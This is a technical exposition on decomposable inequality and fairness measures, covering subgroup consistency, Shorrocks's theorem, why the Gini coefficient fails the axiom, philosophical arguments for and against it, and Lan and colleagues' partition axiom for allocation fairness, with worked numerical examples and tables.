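Suppose pay depends only on education, with 6 for graduates and 2 for everyone else. Region A has one graduate and three non-graduates, and region B has three graduates and one non-graduate. Measured by the mean log deviation, 22 per cent of inequality is between the regions, although moving to the other region would not change anyone's pay. If we group the same people by education, the between-group share is 100 per cent. Together the two shares exceed 100 per cent, so they can't be separate contributions to total inequality.

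A between-group share of zero doesn't rule out an effect of group membership either. If one man earns 2, another earns 6 because he has a degree, and two women with degrees earn 4 each, then men and women both earn 4 on average. The between-group share is therefore zero, yet each woman earns a third less than the man with the same qualification.

The between-group share also doesn't always predict how much inequality would fall if a government closed the gap between the group means. Scaling the incomes in each group of (1, 2 | 3, 6) to give (2, 4 | 2, 4) leaves a mean log deviation of 0.059, exactly the within-group part. But a flat tax of 1.5 on each member of the richer group, paid out equally to the poorer group, gives (2.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 4.5). This also equalizes the means, but it leaves a mean log deviation of 0.079.

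The between-group share also depends on the number of groups. Splitting groups further can raise the between-group part of a generalised entropy measure but never lower it, and the share reaches 100 per cent when everyone is a separate group, though few surveys come near that. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes that the between-group part is often much smaller than the within-group part, and refers to Ravi Kanbur, who questioned in 2006 what such results imply for policy. A share of 10 per cent between two ethnic groups may reflect a large and unjust gap in means, since incomes vary so much inside any large group. Chris Elbers and co-authors proposed in 2008 to compare the between-group part with the highest value possible for the same number and sizes of groups. For two pairs drawn from (1, 2, 3, 6), that maximum is 71 per cent of total inequality by the mean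 log deviation, and the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 6} reaches it.

Questions about causes need other methods. Morduch and Sicular (2002) propose splitting inequality with a regression, which estimates how income varies with several characteristics at once. The regression can include continuous variables such as years of schooling, and it can allow for *endogeneity*, where a characteristic is partly a result of income or shares a hidden cause with it. The estimates are only as good as the regression. Jurkatis and Strehl (2013), in *Dos and Don'ts of Gini Decompositions*, argue that only marginal effects are meaningful for the Gini coefficient. A marginal effect is how much the coefficient would change if the incomes of one group, or from one source, rose slightly. It has a definite meaning, but it applies to small changes and may be a poor guide to closing a large gap.

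## Whether a rise inside one group must raise the total

Additive decomposability requires total inequality to split exactly into parts, but a government with regional policies may only need to know whether reducing inequality within regions reduces it nationally. *Subgroup consistency* requires total inequality to rise whenever inequality rises in one group and stays the same in the others, provided that every group keeps its size and mean. Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, uses a weaker version, which requires only that the total not fall.

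Global relative inequality has fallen since 1975 despite rising inequality within countries. This doesn't violate the axiom, which applies only when group means stay the same, because the countries' means changed.

Subgroup consistency began as a defence of additive decomposability. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, recall that a referee of their 1984 article wanted a conceptual justification for measures that can be broken down by group. They responded with a version of the axiom for poverty. Foster and Shorrocks (1991), in *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, then worked out which poverty indices satisfy it, and found that many that were recent at the time did not.

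The average income of the poorest fifth is not subgroup consistent, so it can rise in every region of a country and still fall nationally. Suppose one region has incomes of (1, 5, 20, 20, 20) and the other has (10, 20, 20, 20, 20). The regional figures are 1 and 10, and the national figure is 3, the average of the two lowest incomes, 1 and 5. If the incomes change to (2, 2, 20, 20, 20) and (11, 20, 20, 20, 20), the regional figures rise to 2 and 11, but the national figure falls to 2. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* warns against using this statistic in regional studies for that reason. With an inequality measure that isn't subgroup consistent, a policy could likewise lower inequality in every region and raise it nationally.

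### Shorrocks's theorem

Every additively decomposable measure is subgroup consistent if its weights are positive, as they are for the generalised entropy class. If group sizes and means stay fixed, the between-group part and the weights do not change, so a rise in one group's inequality must raise the total. An increasing transformation of such a measure, such as the Atkinson index, ranks distributions in the same order and so is also subgroup consistent. Jain's index is a decreasing transformation of GE(2), so a rise in one group's fairness must raise overall fairness under the same conditions. This also follows from the engineers' partition axiom.

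In 1984 Shorrocks proved the converse, without assuming that the measure is differentiable. If total inequality can be computed from each group's size, mean and inequality value, the measure must be an increasing transformation of an additively decomposable one. Adding anonymity, the transfer principle, continuity, scale invariance and replication invariance leaves only

I(x) = F(GE(α)(x))

for some fixed α and some increasing function F.

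Subgroup consistency and continuity together imply that the total can depend on a group A only through its size, its mean and its inequality value. Suppose two versions of A have the same size, mean and inequality, but the total is higher with the first version than with the second. By continuity, we could change the second version so slightly that A's inequality rises but the total stays below the total for the first. The second version would then have more inequality in A but less in total, which subgroup consistency forbids.

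Subgroup consistency requires a transfer inside one pair to change the total in the same direction, whatever the other pair does with its money. The previous section's condition was stricter, requiring the change to be the same amount. The weaker condition allows the Atkinson index but no new way of ranking distributions. Rejecting the rankings of the generalised entropy class therefore requires rejecting subgroup consistency or one of the other axioms, not just exact splits.

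### How the Gini coefficient fails

Suppose group A changes from (4, 6, 20, 40) to (2, 8, 21, 39), while group B stays at (30, 30). The mean of A stays at 17.5. The Gini coefficient of A rises from 0.436 to 0.443, but the Gini coefficient of all six people falls from 0.336 to 0.333.

The rank weights in the Gini formula explain why. *A Paradox for Inequality Indices* (Chakravarty and Sarkar, 2020) also uses these weights. For four people they are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and for six they are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The change in A consists of two transfers. The poorest person gives 2 to the next poorest, which raises inequality, and the richest gives 1 to the person with 20, which lowers it. Each transfer changes the weighted sum by the amount moved times the difference between the two people's weights.

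| | Group A alone | All six people |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest gives 2 to next poorest | +4 | +4 |
| Richest gives 1 to the person with 20 | −2 | −6 |
| Weighted sum | 122 → 124 | 262 → 260 |
| Divided by n × total | 280 | 780 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.436 → 0.443 | 0.336 → 0.333 |

The people with 20 and 40 are neighbours in A's ranking, but in the whole population the two members of B rank between them, so the same transfer counts three times as much. Adding up the gaps between people leads to the same result. When 20 becomes 21 and 40 becomes 39, both incomes move closer to the two people at 30, which removes 4 from the sum of the gaps. The changes at the bottom cancel out because one poor person moves further from B and the other moves closer by the same amount.

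The result therefore depends on B's size and its position relative to A. If B had only one member, with 30, the overall coefficient would be 0.384 before and after the change in A. If B were at (50, 50), above everyone in A, the coefficient would rise from 0.375 to 0.376.

A policy can lower the Gini coefficient in every region of a country and still raise the national figure. Suppose the distributions in a country's two regions change from (2, 8, 21, 39) to (4, 6, 20, 40) in region A and from (29.5, 30.5) to (30, 30) in region B. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.443 to 0.436 in region A and from 0.008 to zero in region B, but rises from 0.335 to 0.336 nationally.

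*A Unified Approach* points out that such reversals require the groups' income ranges to overlap. In the usual split, the overlap term outweighs the change within the group. A split without that term doesn't prevent the reversal, because the total itself still moves in the opposite direction. With Heikkuri and Schief's method, the within-group part in the original example rises from 0.156 to 0.159, so the between-group part has to fall from 0.179 to 0.174, although neither group's mean has changed.

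The other measures behave differently on the same six people.

| Measure | Group A | All six people |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.436 → 0.443 | 0.336 → 0.333 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.397 → 0.492 | 0.298 → 0.362 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.327 → 0.389 | 0.258 → 0.304 |
| Theil index | 0.334 → 0.350 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| GE(2) | 0.338 → 0.329 | 0.184 → 0.180 |

GE(2) differs from the other measures on whether A became more unequal, but its value for the total moves in the same direction as its value for A. The measures can differ because A's Lorenz curves cross. The poorest person has lost half their income, while the poorest three together have gained.

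The Gini coefficient of the whole population can move in the opposite direction to A's only when A's Lorenz curves before and after the change cross, as they do here. If A's curve had moved outwards or inwards everywhere, a series of transfers in one direction would turn one version of A into the other. The same transfers would also take place within the whole population, so, by the transfer principle, the Gini coefficient of all six people would move the same way as A's. A region that reduces its inequality by every measure satisfying the transfer principle therefore cannot raise the national Gini coefficient by doing so. This makes the failure less alarming but not rare, since Lorenz curves often cross in practice.

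### The case for the axiom

The argument from *policy coherence* is that successful regional programmes ought to improve the national figure. Foster and colleagues call this a central requirement for policy, and their own work grew out of it. Erik Thorbecke was advising on Kenya's development plan for 1979–1983, and the planners needed to know where the poor lived and who they were. In a 1977 study of poverty in Malaysia, Sudhir Anand had already used Sen's poverty index for the country but had to fall back on the headcount for his regional profile, because Sen's index can't be broken down by group.

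The argument assumes that the national measure should improve when every region makes progress, and that a region's own inequality, calculated without reference to anyone outside it, is the right measure of its progress. Critics can accept the first assumption and reject the second. In the backwards example, the person in A who goes from 21 to 20 falls further behind both members of B, and the one who goes from 39 to 40 moves further ahead of them. A's own Gini coefficient leaves out both of these changes relative to B, so it is at least debatable whether A has made progress for the country as a whole.

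A more general reason is *separability*, the idea that people unaffected by a choice should not alter the comparison between the options. B has (30, 30) either way, so whether (4, 6, 20, 40) is more equal than (2, 8, 21, 39) should not depend on B. Adler's defence of the transfer principle set bystanders aside on similar grounds.

As a principle about inequality, however, separability is false in this general form. Suppose two people in a society of four go from 1 each to 2 each. The change creates perfect equality if the other two have 2 each, but destroys it if they have 1 each. On every sensible measure, then, whether inequality rises or falls depends on what the unaffected pair have. A defender therefore needs a narrower premise, that unaffected people are irrelevant when the affected group's *mean* stays the same. The reason would be that the group as a whole is then no better or worse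 off relative to anyone else.

People who think of inequality as a relation between individuals will deny that narrower premise. The person with 20 is behind two particular people with 30, and gaining a unit brings that person closer to both, whatever happens to the average of A. Separability is much more plausible for judging how *good* a distribution is than for judging how equal it is, if its goodness depends on how each person's life goes.

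### The case against it

Sen (1997) raised the main objection in new material for *On Economic Inequality*, written with James Foster, who had helped introduce the axiom thirteen years earlier. They argued that how bad a person's position is may depend on people outside that person's group. If so, how much the inequality within a group matters can depend on who else is in the society, and a rise within the group need not raise overall inequality.

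The objection has two premises. The first is that how bad a person's position is depends partly on how it compares with other people's. The second is that the relevant comparisons include people outside the group in which the analyst has placed that person. A supporter of the axiom can deny the first by treating inequality as the spread of a list of numbers, without claiming anything about anybody's position. Denying the second is plausible for some groups, such as countries with little contact, but hardly for the men and women of one town.

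Temkin's idea of complaints leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about how people feel. If each person has a complaint against everyone better off, as large as the gap between them, then in the six-person example the complaints within A rise from 122 to 124 while the overall total falls from 262 to 260. The total falls because it also includes complaints involving people outside A, and these fall by more than the complaints within A rise.

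Branko Milanovic bases a similar point on welfare in *Why We All Care About Inequality (But Are Loath to Admit It)*. He argues that people take their income as a sign of how society values them, so other people's incomes affect their own welfare. He adds that there is no point in studying inequality between groups that do not interact, such as the Japanese and the Maya of the fifteenth century. This is a problem for the axiom. Outsiders can reasonably be left out of the comparison when groups ignore each other, but the total is then of little use, and groups whose total is interesting probably do interact.

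A supporter of the axiom has a good reply to Milanovic's version. If B's members feel differently about their 30 when A changes, they are affected, and an analyst who cares about this should measure welfare instead of income. Their welfare has changed, so the axiom's conditions may not hold and there may be no violation. The reply doesn't work against Temkin, because the complaints he describes exist whether or not anybody's welfare changes.

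Even people who accept that outsiders matter may doubt that rank is the right way to include them. Thorbecke doubted it in the case of Sen's poverty index, which weights each poor person's shortfall by their rank among the poor. Sen justified the ranks as a measure of relative deprivation, and in a 1979 lecture at Cornell he contrasted his approach with a separable "Thorbecke position". Foster and colleagues suggest that rank weights respond too little to a person's own condition and perhaps too much to the exact conditions of others. They note that the sociologist W. G. Runciman described the size of a relative deprivation as the distance between a person's situation and the one they desire. That distance could be the shortfall from the poverty line, which does not depend on anyone else's situation.

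This reply is stronger for poverty than for inequality. A poverty line gives each person a fixed standard, and *A Unified Approach* observes that this is why a poverty measure has no between-group part when it is split by group. Inequality has no such line. The mean comes closest, and generalised entropy measures use it as their standard, but the two sides disagree about whether people should be compared with the mean or with each other.

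### Whether the groups have to matter morally

Whether a rise in inequality inside one group must raise the total may depend on the group. A rise within a region, a caste or a sex could matter in itself, while a rise among people who live in odd-numbered houses does not. One could then try to require consistency only for groups that matter.

An anonymous measure can't be consistent for castes alone. Suppose it is consistent when six people are divided into four members of one caste and two of another. Because the measure doesn't depend on who receives each income, it must also be consistent for every other division of six people into four and two, including arbitrary ones. A measure that satisfies the axiom for castes but not for groups based on house numbers must therefore depend on who belongs to which caste, which violates anonymity.

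Subramanian (2004), in *Social Groups and Economic Poverty*, argues that there is a good reason to give up the requirement that a rise inside one group must raise the total. Suppose half the people in a society belong to a historically oppressed group. In that group 70 per cent are poor, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. If redistribution changes these rates to 60 and 40 per cent, the national headcount stays at 50 per cent, although the two groups now share the burden more evenly. Subramanian therefore considers a further axiom, *subgroup sensitivity*, which requires total poverty to fall when a redistribution among the poor makes the poorer group less poor and the other group poorer, without reversing their order.

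He proves that no poverty measure can satisfy this axiom together with anonymity and the requirement that poverty fall whenever a poor person gains. The proof uses a poverty line of 50, with poor incomes of (10, 20) in one group and (30, 40) in the other. If the person with 20 and the person with 30 swap incomes, the groups become (10, 30) and (20, 40), which are closer together. Subgroup sensitivity then requires poverty to fall, but anonymity requires it to stay the same.

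The new axiom also conflicts with the transfer principle. In (10, 25 | 15, 30), the person with 25 can give 5 to the person with 15, which produces (10, 20 | 20, 30). The two people now have the same amount, but the money has gone from the poorer group to the richer one, moving the group means from 17.5 and 22.5 to 15 and 25. Subramanian thinks that a transfer that would count as an improvement within a single group need not count as one between members of different groups.

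Whether groups matter morally affects the choice of axiom, but it doesn't justify a restricted version of subgroup consistency. If the groups matter in themselves, consistency is too weak, because it doesn't require a measure to give any weight to the gap between them. If they don't, the case for consistency rests on separability or administrative convenience. Convenience is an advantage when a ministry sets inequality targets for its regions, and it favours the mean log deviation or the Theil index over the Gini coefficient.

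Subramanian also thinks the choice should depend on the purpose. He finds the Gini coefficient easier to interpret than the Theil index and recommends it for simply ranking distributions, but not for studying what each group contributes to the total. The six-person example is not an objection to using the Gini coefficient to describe how all the members of a society stand in relation to one another. But analysts who use it this way should not present a region's own Gini coefficient as that region's contribution to the national one.

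## The partition axiom for allocation fairness

Network engineers also compute fairness group by group, but they multiply the parts, whereas economists add them. The *partition axiom* of Lan and colleagues requires overall fairness to equal fairness between groups times an average of fairness within groups, for every way of grouping the users. Of their five axioms, it does the most to determine the f_β family. Lan notes that the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom in John Nash's theory of bargaining, has a similar role. Nash's axiom contributes most to his uniqueness result, many people regard it as a value statement, and replacing it can lead to a different solution.

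The average in the partition axiom need not be the ordinary one. A *generalised mean* of two scores a and b applies a function g to both, takes a weighted average and then undoes g:

M(a, b) = g⁻¹(s₁·g(a) + s₂·g(b))

The weights s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to one. The function g, called the *generator*, is continuous and either always rises or always falls. Taking g(y) = y gives the arithmetic mean, g(y) = log y gives the geometric mean, and g(y) = 1/y gives the harmonic mean. With equal weights, these means of 2 and 8 are 5, 4 and 3.2. A generalised mean lies between the two scores and rises when either of them does.

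Now suppose that an analyst sorts the users into groups x¹ and x², with totals w₁ and w₂. The axiom requires

f(x) = f(w₁, w₂) · g⁻¹(s₁·g(f(x¹)) + s₂·g(f(x²)))

The first factor treats each group as a single user who holds the group's total. In the f_β family, the generator is g(y) = |y|^β, and the weights are proportional to w₁^(1−β) and w₂^(1−β). The absolute value matters only for β above 1, where scores are negative. An analyst with more than two groups can apply the rule repeatedly.

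### Two groupings of four users

At β = −1, the mean is harmonic and the weights are proportional to the squares of the group totals. The score of any list is the square of its total divided by the sum of the squares of its entries.

In (1, 2 | 3, 6), the group totals are 3 and 9, so the first factor is 144/90 = 1.6. Each group scores 1.8, so their weighted mean is 1.8 whatever the weights. The product of the two factors is 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88.

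The grouping (1, 6 | 2, 3) is a harder test because the groups have different scores. Their totals are 7 and 5, which makes the first factor 144/74 = 1.946. The first group's score is 49/37 = 1.324 and the second's is 25/13 = 1.923. With weights of 49/74 and 25/74, their harmonic mean is 1.48, and 1.946 × 1.48 is again 2.88. With an arithmetic mean and the same weights, the product would be 2.97, so the score would depend on the grouping.

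An operator can therefore compute the overall score from each region's total and score, without seeing any user's record.

The first factor compares group totals, not averages per person, so it is easy to misread. If four users have 3 each and the groups are (3, 3, 3 | 3), the totals are 9 and 3, and the first factor is again 1.6, whereas two equal totals would score 2. The within-group mean is 2.5, so the overall score is 4, as it should be for four equal users. The 1.6 is therefore not evidence of unfairness between the groups. The between-group part of a generalised entropy measure compares means, so it is zero here.

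### Deriving the family

The derivation starts from equal splits. As explained earlier, the partition and saturation axioms imply that an equal split among n users has a score of nʳ. We can take r = 1, since any other r only raises the absolute value of every score to the power r.

The next step finds the scores for two users. Take four users with one unit each, who score 4 together, and put one in the first group and three in the second. The groups have totals of 1 and 3, and because their members are equal, they also score 1 and 3. The axiom then requires 4 = f(1, 3) · M(1, 3). At β = −1, the weights are 1/10 and 9/10, so the harmonic mean is 2.5 and f(1, 3) is 1.6. For any whole numbers a and b, the same argument gives

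f(a, b) = (a + b) / M(a, b)

Scale invariance extends this formula to fractions, and continuity extends it to all positive amounts.

The scores for two users determine the scores for any larger number, because an analyst can add users one at a time. For example, (1, 2, 3 | 6) has equal group totals, so the first factor is 2. The first group scores 36/14 = 2.571, and the single user scores 1. Their harmonic mean with equal weights is 1.44, so the overall score is again 2 × 1.44 = 2.88. The existence and uniqueness theorems in the 2010 conference paper are based on this idea of adding users one at a time, and they give one measure for each generator compatible with the axioms.

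Scale invariance rules out most generators. Since (1, 3) and (2, 6) must have the same score, M(2, 6) has to be twice M(1, 3). If g(y) = e^y and the weights are proportional to the group totals, M(1, 3) is 2.756 and M(2, 6) is 5.718, so doubling both users' amounts would lower the score from 1.45 to 1.40. If the weights are proportional to a power of the totals, w^ρ, the only scale-invariant choices are the logarithm and the powers y^β, apart from rescalings that leave the mean unchanged.

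The remaining question is which power ρ to use in the weights. At β = −1, weights proportional to the totals themselves (ρ = 1) would give every pair of users a score of 2, however unequal they were. The list (1, 1, 2) would then score 2.67 when grouped as (1, 1 | 2) but 3.2 when grouped as (1 | 1, 2). To find the right power for any β, we can require the groupings (1, 1 | t) and (1 | 1, t) to give the same score for every t. As t approaches 1, this leads to

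4^λ = 2^λ + 2, where λ = ρ + β

If u stands for 2^λ, the equation is u² − u − 2 = 0, and its only positive solution is u = 2. So λ = 1, which makes the weights proportional to w^(1−β), and adding users one at a time gives

f_β(x) = sign(1 − β) · [Σ sᵢ^(1−β)]^(1/β)

The sign makes larger values fairer. To check that the formula works for every grouping, let W be the overall total and let P be the sum in the brackets for a given list. A user's share of W is the group's share of W times the user's share of the group, so

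P(x) = (w₁/W)^(1−β) · P(x¹) + (w₂/W)^(1−β) · P(x²)

Dividing both sides by P(w₁, w₂) turns the right side into a weighted average of P(x¹) and P(x²), and raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the partition axiom.

### Special cases

The table shows how the score of (1, 2, 3, 6) changes with β. For a fixed number of users, the measure in the last column ranks allocations in the same order as the score, or in the reverse order if it measures inequality.

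| β | f_β | Value | Measure with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | total / largest amount | 2 | largest share |
| −1 | n × Jain's index | 2.88 | GE(2) |
| → 0 | e raised to the entropy | 3.32 | Theil index |
| ½ | (Σ √sᵢ)² | 3.63 | Atkinson index, ε = ½ |
| 1 | number of users | 4 | none |
| 2 | −√(Σ 1/sᵢ) | −4.90 | Atkinson index, ε = 2 |
| → ∞ | −total / smallest amount | −12 | smallest share |

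Lan calls the measures with β below 1 a generalised Jain's index, and the 2010 paper presents β as a way to tune the index's resolution. As β rises towards 1, the score of every allocation that gives everyone something approaches n, so these allocations become harder to tell apart.

The identity linking f_β to the generalised entropy class, stated earlier without proof, takes one line of algebra. Let α = 1 − β, with β below 1. Since sᵢ = xᵢ/(nμ),

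Σ sᵢ^α = n^(1−α) · (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α = n^(1−α) · [1 + α(α − 1)·GE(α)]

and raising both sides to the power 1/β = 1/(1 − α) gives

f_β = n · [1 + α(α − 1)·GE(α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is above 1, a rise in GE(α) increases the bracketed term, but the outer exponent is negative, so f_β falls. When α is between 0 and 1, a rise in GE(α) decreases the bracketed term and the outer exponent is positive, so f_β also falls. The two families therefore rank allocations alike when n is fixed.

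At β = 0 the outer power is undefined, so we take the limit. As β approaches zero, GE(1 − β) approaches the Theil index T, and the bracket is approximately 1 − βT. Since (1 − βT)^(1/β) tends to e^(−T), the score tends to n·e^(−T). For (1, 2, 3, 6) this is 4 × e^(−0.187) = 3.32. T equals ln n minus the entropy, so the score is e raised to the entropy. The generator here is the logarithm, with weights proportional to the group totals. Taking logarithms of the partition axiom turns the product into a sum. For (1, 2 | 3, 6), the entropy is 0.562 between the groups and 0.637 within them, which adds up to 1.199.

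The engineers' multiplication and the economists' addition are thus two ways of writing the same equation. Substituting the formula for GE(α) into the equation for P gives

1 + α(α − 1)·GE(α) = Σ p^(1−α)·q^α · [1 + α(α − 1)·GE_g(α)]

where p is a group's share of the people, q is its share of the total and GE_g(α) is its own inequality. These are the weights of the generalised entropy class, and rearranging the equation gives the additive split. The mean log deviation has no counterpart among the engineers' measures because its split uses the number of people in each group. The partition axiom uses only each group's total and score.

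### How Schur-concavity follows

The partition axiom also extends a judgement about two users to any number of users. Suppose the person with 6 in (1, 2, 3, 6) gives one unit to the person with 1, and these two form one group while everybody else forms the other. The transfer changes neither group's total, so the first factor, the weights and the other group's score stay the same. Only the pair's score changes, rising from 1.324 to 1.690 at β = −1. A generalised mean rises when one of its entries rises, so the overall score must also rise, from 2.88 to 3.43.

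By the same argument, if fairness for two users rises whenever the gap between them shrinks, then an equalising transfer between any two users raises fairness in a population of any size. The measure is also anonymous, so it is Schur-concave. For β above 1, where scores are negative, the argument applies to their absolute values, which the transfer reduces.

This argument uses the same separability as subgroup consistency, so anyone who rejects subgroup consistency has a reason to reject the partition axiom. In the earlier example of six people, the Gini coefficient rose within a group of four but fell for all six. A fairness score that ranks allocations by the Gini coefficient therefore cannot satisfy the partition axiom. Lan writes that the family, with its efficiency factor, unifies all known measures that are both global (they give one number for the whole system) and decomposable (that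 number can be calculated from the values for the system's parts). The Gini coefficient is global but not decomposable. Tsang and Shehadeh's axioms for rank-weighted measures include neither scale invariance nor a partition axiom, and the absolute Gini coefficient (the Gini coefficient times the mean) satisfies them. Tsang and Shehadeh conclude that their framework and that of Lan and colleagues describe different classes of measures.

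### A gap in the uniqueness proof

According to their abstracts, the 2009 preprint *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* and the conference paper only construct a family of measures. They build it from power functions and leave open whether other generators might work. Lan and Chiang's longer 2010 report, *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness in Resource Allocation*, makes the stronger claim that only logarithms and powers can be generators. The abstract of their 2011 paper also announces a proof that the family is unique.

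The longer report uses a different form of the axiom. It compares two allocations, x and y, whose groups have the same totals:

f(x)/f(y) = g⁻¹(s₁·g(f(x¹)/f(y¹)) + s₂·g(f(x²)/f(y²)))

If y has one user per group, and each user holds their group's total, this reduces to the earlier form because a single user scores 1.

A later critic calls this version of the axiom incorrect and finds two faults in the proof. One is an algebraic error. The proof defines K as (u/v)^(1/ρ), but the exponents on the two sides of an equation match only if K is (u/v)^ρ. Changing the definition corrects that line, so the error may be only a slip, though someone would have to recheck the later steps.

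The other, more serious fault is that the proof assumes the weights are proportional to a power of the group totals, while the axiom requires only that suitable weights exist for each comparison. If the weights can differ between comparisons, the axiom requires only that the overall ratio lie between the ratios for the two groups (or equal them if they are the same). Whether it does is independent of g, so any generator would work with suitable weights. The axiom therefore doesn't imply that g must be a logarithm or a power.

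Adding the missing assumption to the axiom doesn't solve the problem, as two comparisons at β = −1 show. In each comparison, both groups have a total of 1.

- If x is (1 | 1) and y is (½, ½ | 1), the scores are 2 and 2.67, and their ratio is 0.75.
- If x is (½, ½ | 1) and y is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1), the scores are 2.67 and 3.2, and their ratio is 0.83.

In both comparisons, the ratio is ½ for the first group and 1 for the second. If the weights depended only on the group totals, the overall ratios would have to be equal. But the first group's weight must be 1/3 in the first comparison and 1/5 in the second. The same conflict arises for every β below 1 except 0. At β = 0, the score comes from entropy, and weights proportional to the totals work.

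The criticism doesn't affect the version in the conference paper, which explicitly assumes that the weights depend on the totals. The implicit reference allocation there has one user in each group, so the totals describe it completely. The f_β family satisfies that version exactly.

Calling the axiom itself "incorrect" seems too strong, even for the longer report, because every f_β with β below 1 satisfies it when everyone has something and the weights can vary between comparisons. The conclusion about the measures may also be right, since a different proof could probably derive the f_β family from the axiom as written, although the 2010 proof does not. If two allocations have the same group totals and the same group scores, all the ratios are 1, so the axiom implies that their overall scores are equal. This is close to the condition that, in Shorrocks's 1984 theorem, leads to the rankings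 of the generalised entropy class when combined with anonymity and the transfer principle.

### The repaired theorem

The critic's repair adds anonymity as an axiom and strengthens the partition axiom. The weights may now depend on the whole reference allocation y, but they must be a fixed, continuous function of it for each pair of group sizes. Anonymity adds a restriction, because Lan and Chiang say that the family in their 2011 paper includes asymmetric measures.

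The next step in the proof is to derive the weights. Three groups can be combined by merging either the first two or the last two before adding the remaining one. Both orders must give the same overall ratio, whatever the ratios for the separate groups, so each group must have the same weight either way. This is possible only if each group's weight is proportional to a positive quantity, its "content", that adds up when groups merge. Scale invariance then implies that a group's content is the sum of its members' amounts, each raised to some power ρ.

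At β = −1, ρ is 2. The two groups in (½, ½ | 1) have contents ½ and 1, so the first group's weight is 1/3. In (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1) the contents are ¼ and 1, so the first group's weight is 1/5. These are the weights required in the two comparisons. If a group has only one member, its content is its total raised to the power ρ. The original proof assumed this formula for groups of any size.

The argument then follows the earlier derivation. Scale invariance limits the generator to a logarithm or a power, and different groupings of three users determine ρ. The repaired theorem also requires (1, 0) to score strictly lower than (½, ½). The original starvation axiom allows a tie, so a measure that gives every allocation a score of 1 satisfies all five original axioms.

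The theorem covers fewer measures than the original family. It requires a positive score that is continuous even where somebody has nothing, which leaves only f_β with β below 1, raised to any positive power. Measures with β above 1 are excluded because their scores are negative and have no finite value when anybody has nothing. Their rankings are still compatible with the partition equation when everyone has something. At β = 2, for example, the rescaled score −1/f_β of (1, 2 | 3, 6) is 0.433 between the groups and 0.471 within each group, and their product is the overall score, 0.204. The rescaled score falls to zero when anyone has nothing, so a version of the theorem that allowed scores of zero might include it.

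The critic presents the result as a characterisation of a "generalised Atkinson index". For β between 0 and 1, the name fits. With ε = β,

f_β = n · (1 − A)^((1−ε)/ε)

where A is the Atkinson index. At ε = ½ this is simply n(1 − A), so the score of 3.63 for (1, 2, 3, 6) means that 1 − A is 0.906. By that standard, an equal split of 10.88 units would be as good as the actual split of 12.

For negative β, the name is misleading. Jain's index corresponds to ε = −1, which describes a society that prefers inequality. Such a society would rate (1, 2, 3, 6) as highly as an equal split of 3.54 each, which is above the mean of 3, so A is −0.18. The score still rises with equality because the outer power (1 − ε)/ε is also negative, and 1.18⁻² gives Jain's index of 0.72. The theorem excludes the Atkinson indices with ε of 1 or more, which give the most weight to the poorest.

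## Whether the axioms single out one measure

The theorems of Shorrocks and of Lan and colleagues each lead to a family of measures with a parameter, so anyone who accepts the axioms still has to choose the parameter's value. Anyone who rejects one of the axioms has even more measures to choose from. The table shows which axioms the main measures satisfy, assuming everyone has a positive amount.

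| Measure | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Replication invariance | Continuity | Additive decomposability | Subgroup consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theil index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean log deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GE(2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Atkinson index | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
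| Jain's index | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance of logarithms | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Poverty headcount | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The headcount, which here uses a fixed poverty line, has no between-group part, so it doesn't meet the definition of additive decomposability, although a country's headcount is the population-weighted average of its regions' headcounts. The variance of logarithms splits exactly into within-group and between-group parts only if geometric means represent the groups. Every measure in the table except the headcount also satisfies the starvation axiom.

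Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, presents anonymity, replication invariance, the transfer principle and scale invariance as the standard axioms. Both the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation satisfy all four, so Cowell asks what else is needed to arrive at a specific index.

For two people, scale invariance and the transfer principle essentially require an inequality measure to be an increasing function of b/a, where a is the smaller income and b the larger, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out. All such functions rank two-person allocations in the same order, so the two axioms essentially determine the ranking.

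With three or more people, measures can rank distributions differently, and researchers are still finding new ones. Cascos and Tarsia build measures from *expectiles*. The expectile at level q is the amount e at which q times the total excess above e equals (1 − q) times the total shortfall below e. The expectile at q = ½ is the mean. For (1, 2, 3, 6), the expectiles at ¼ and ¾ are 2.25 and 4, a gap of 0.58 times the mean. For (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), they are 2.17 and 3.5, a gap of 0.44 times the mean. Cascos and Tarsia combine expectiles at all levels, and their indices never rise after an equalising transfer.

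The standard axioms are sometimes enough to establish that inequality rose. In Cowell's figures for the United States, average household income rose between 1974 and 2004 from $9,324 to $10,264 in the bottom fifth and from $95,576 to $151,593 in the top fifth. The Lorenz curve for 1974 dominates the one for 2004, so every measure that satisfies the standard axioms shows a rise in inequality between the fifths. The axioms don't determine the size of the rise. Calculated from the averages for all five fifths, the Gini coefficient rose by 16 per cent, from 0.371 to 0.432, and its square rose by 36 per cent.

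### What the parameter decides

Adding continuity and subgroup consistency to the standard axioms excludes the Gini coefficient and leaves only the rankings of the generalised entropy class. The parameter α then sets how much a gap at the bottom counts relative to a gap at the top. If two people have about x each, a small transfer that narrows the gap between them lowers GE(α) by an amount proportional to x^(α−2).

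| α | Weight of a gap near 1, relative to the same gap near 10 | GE(α) for (1, 2, 3, 6) | GE(α) for (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| ½ | 32 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| −1 | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.545 |

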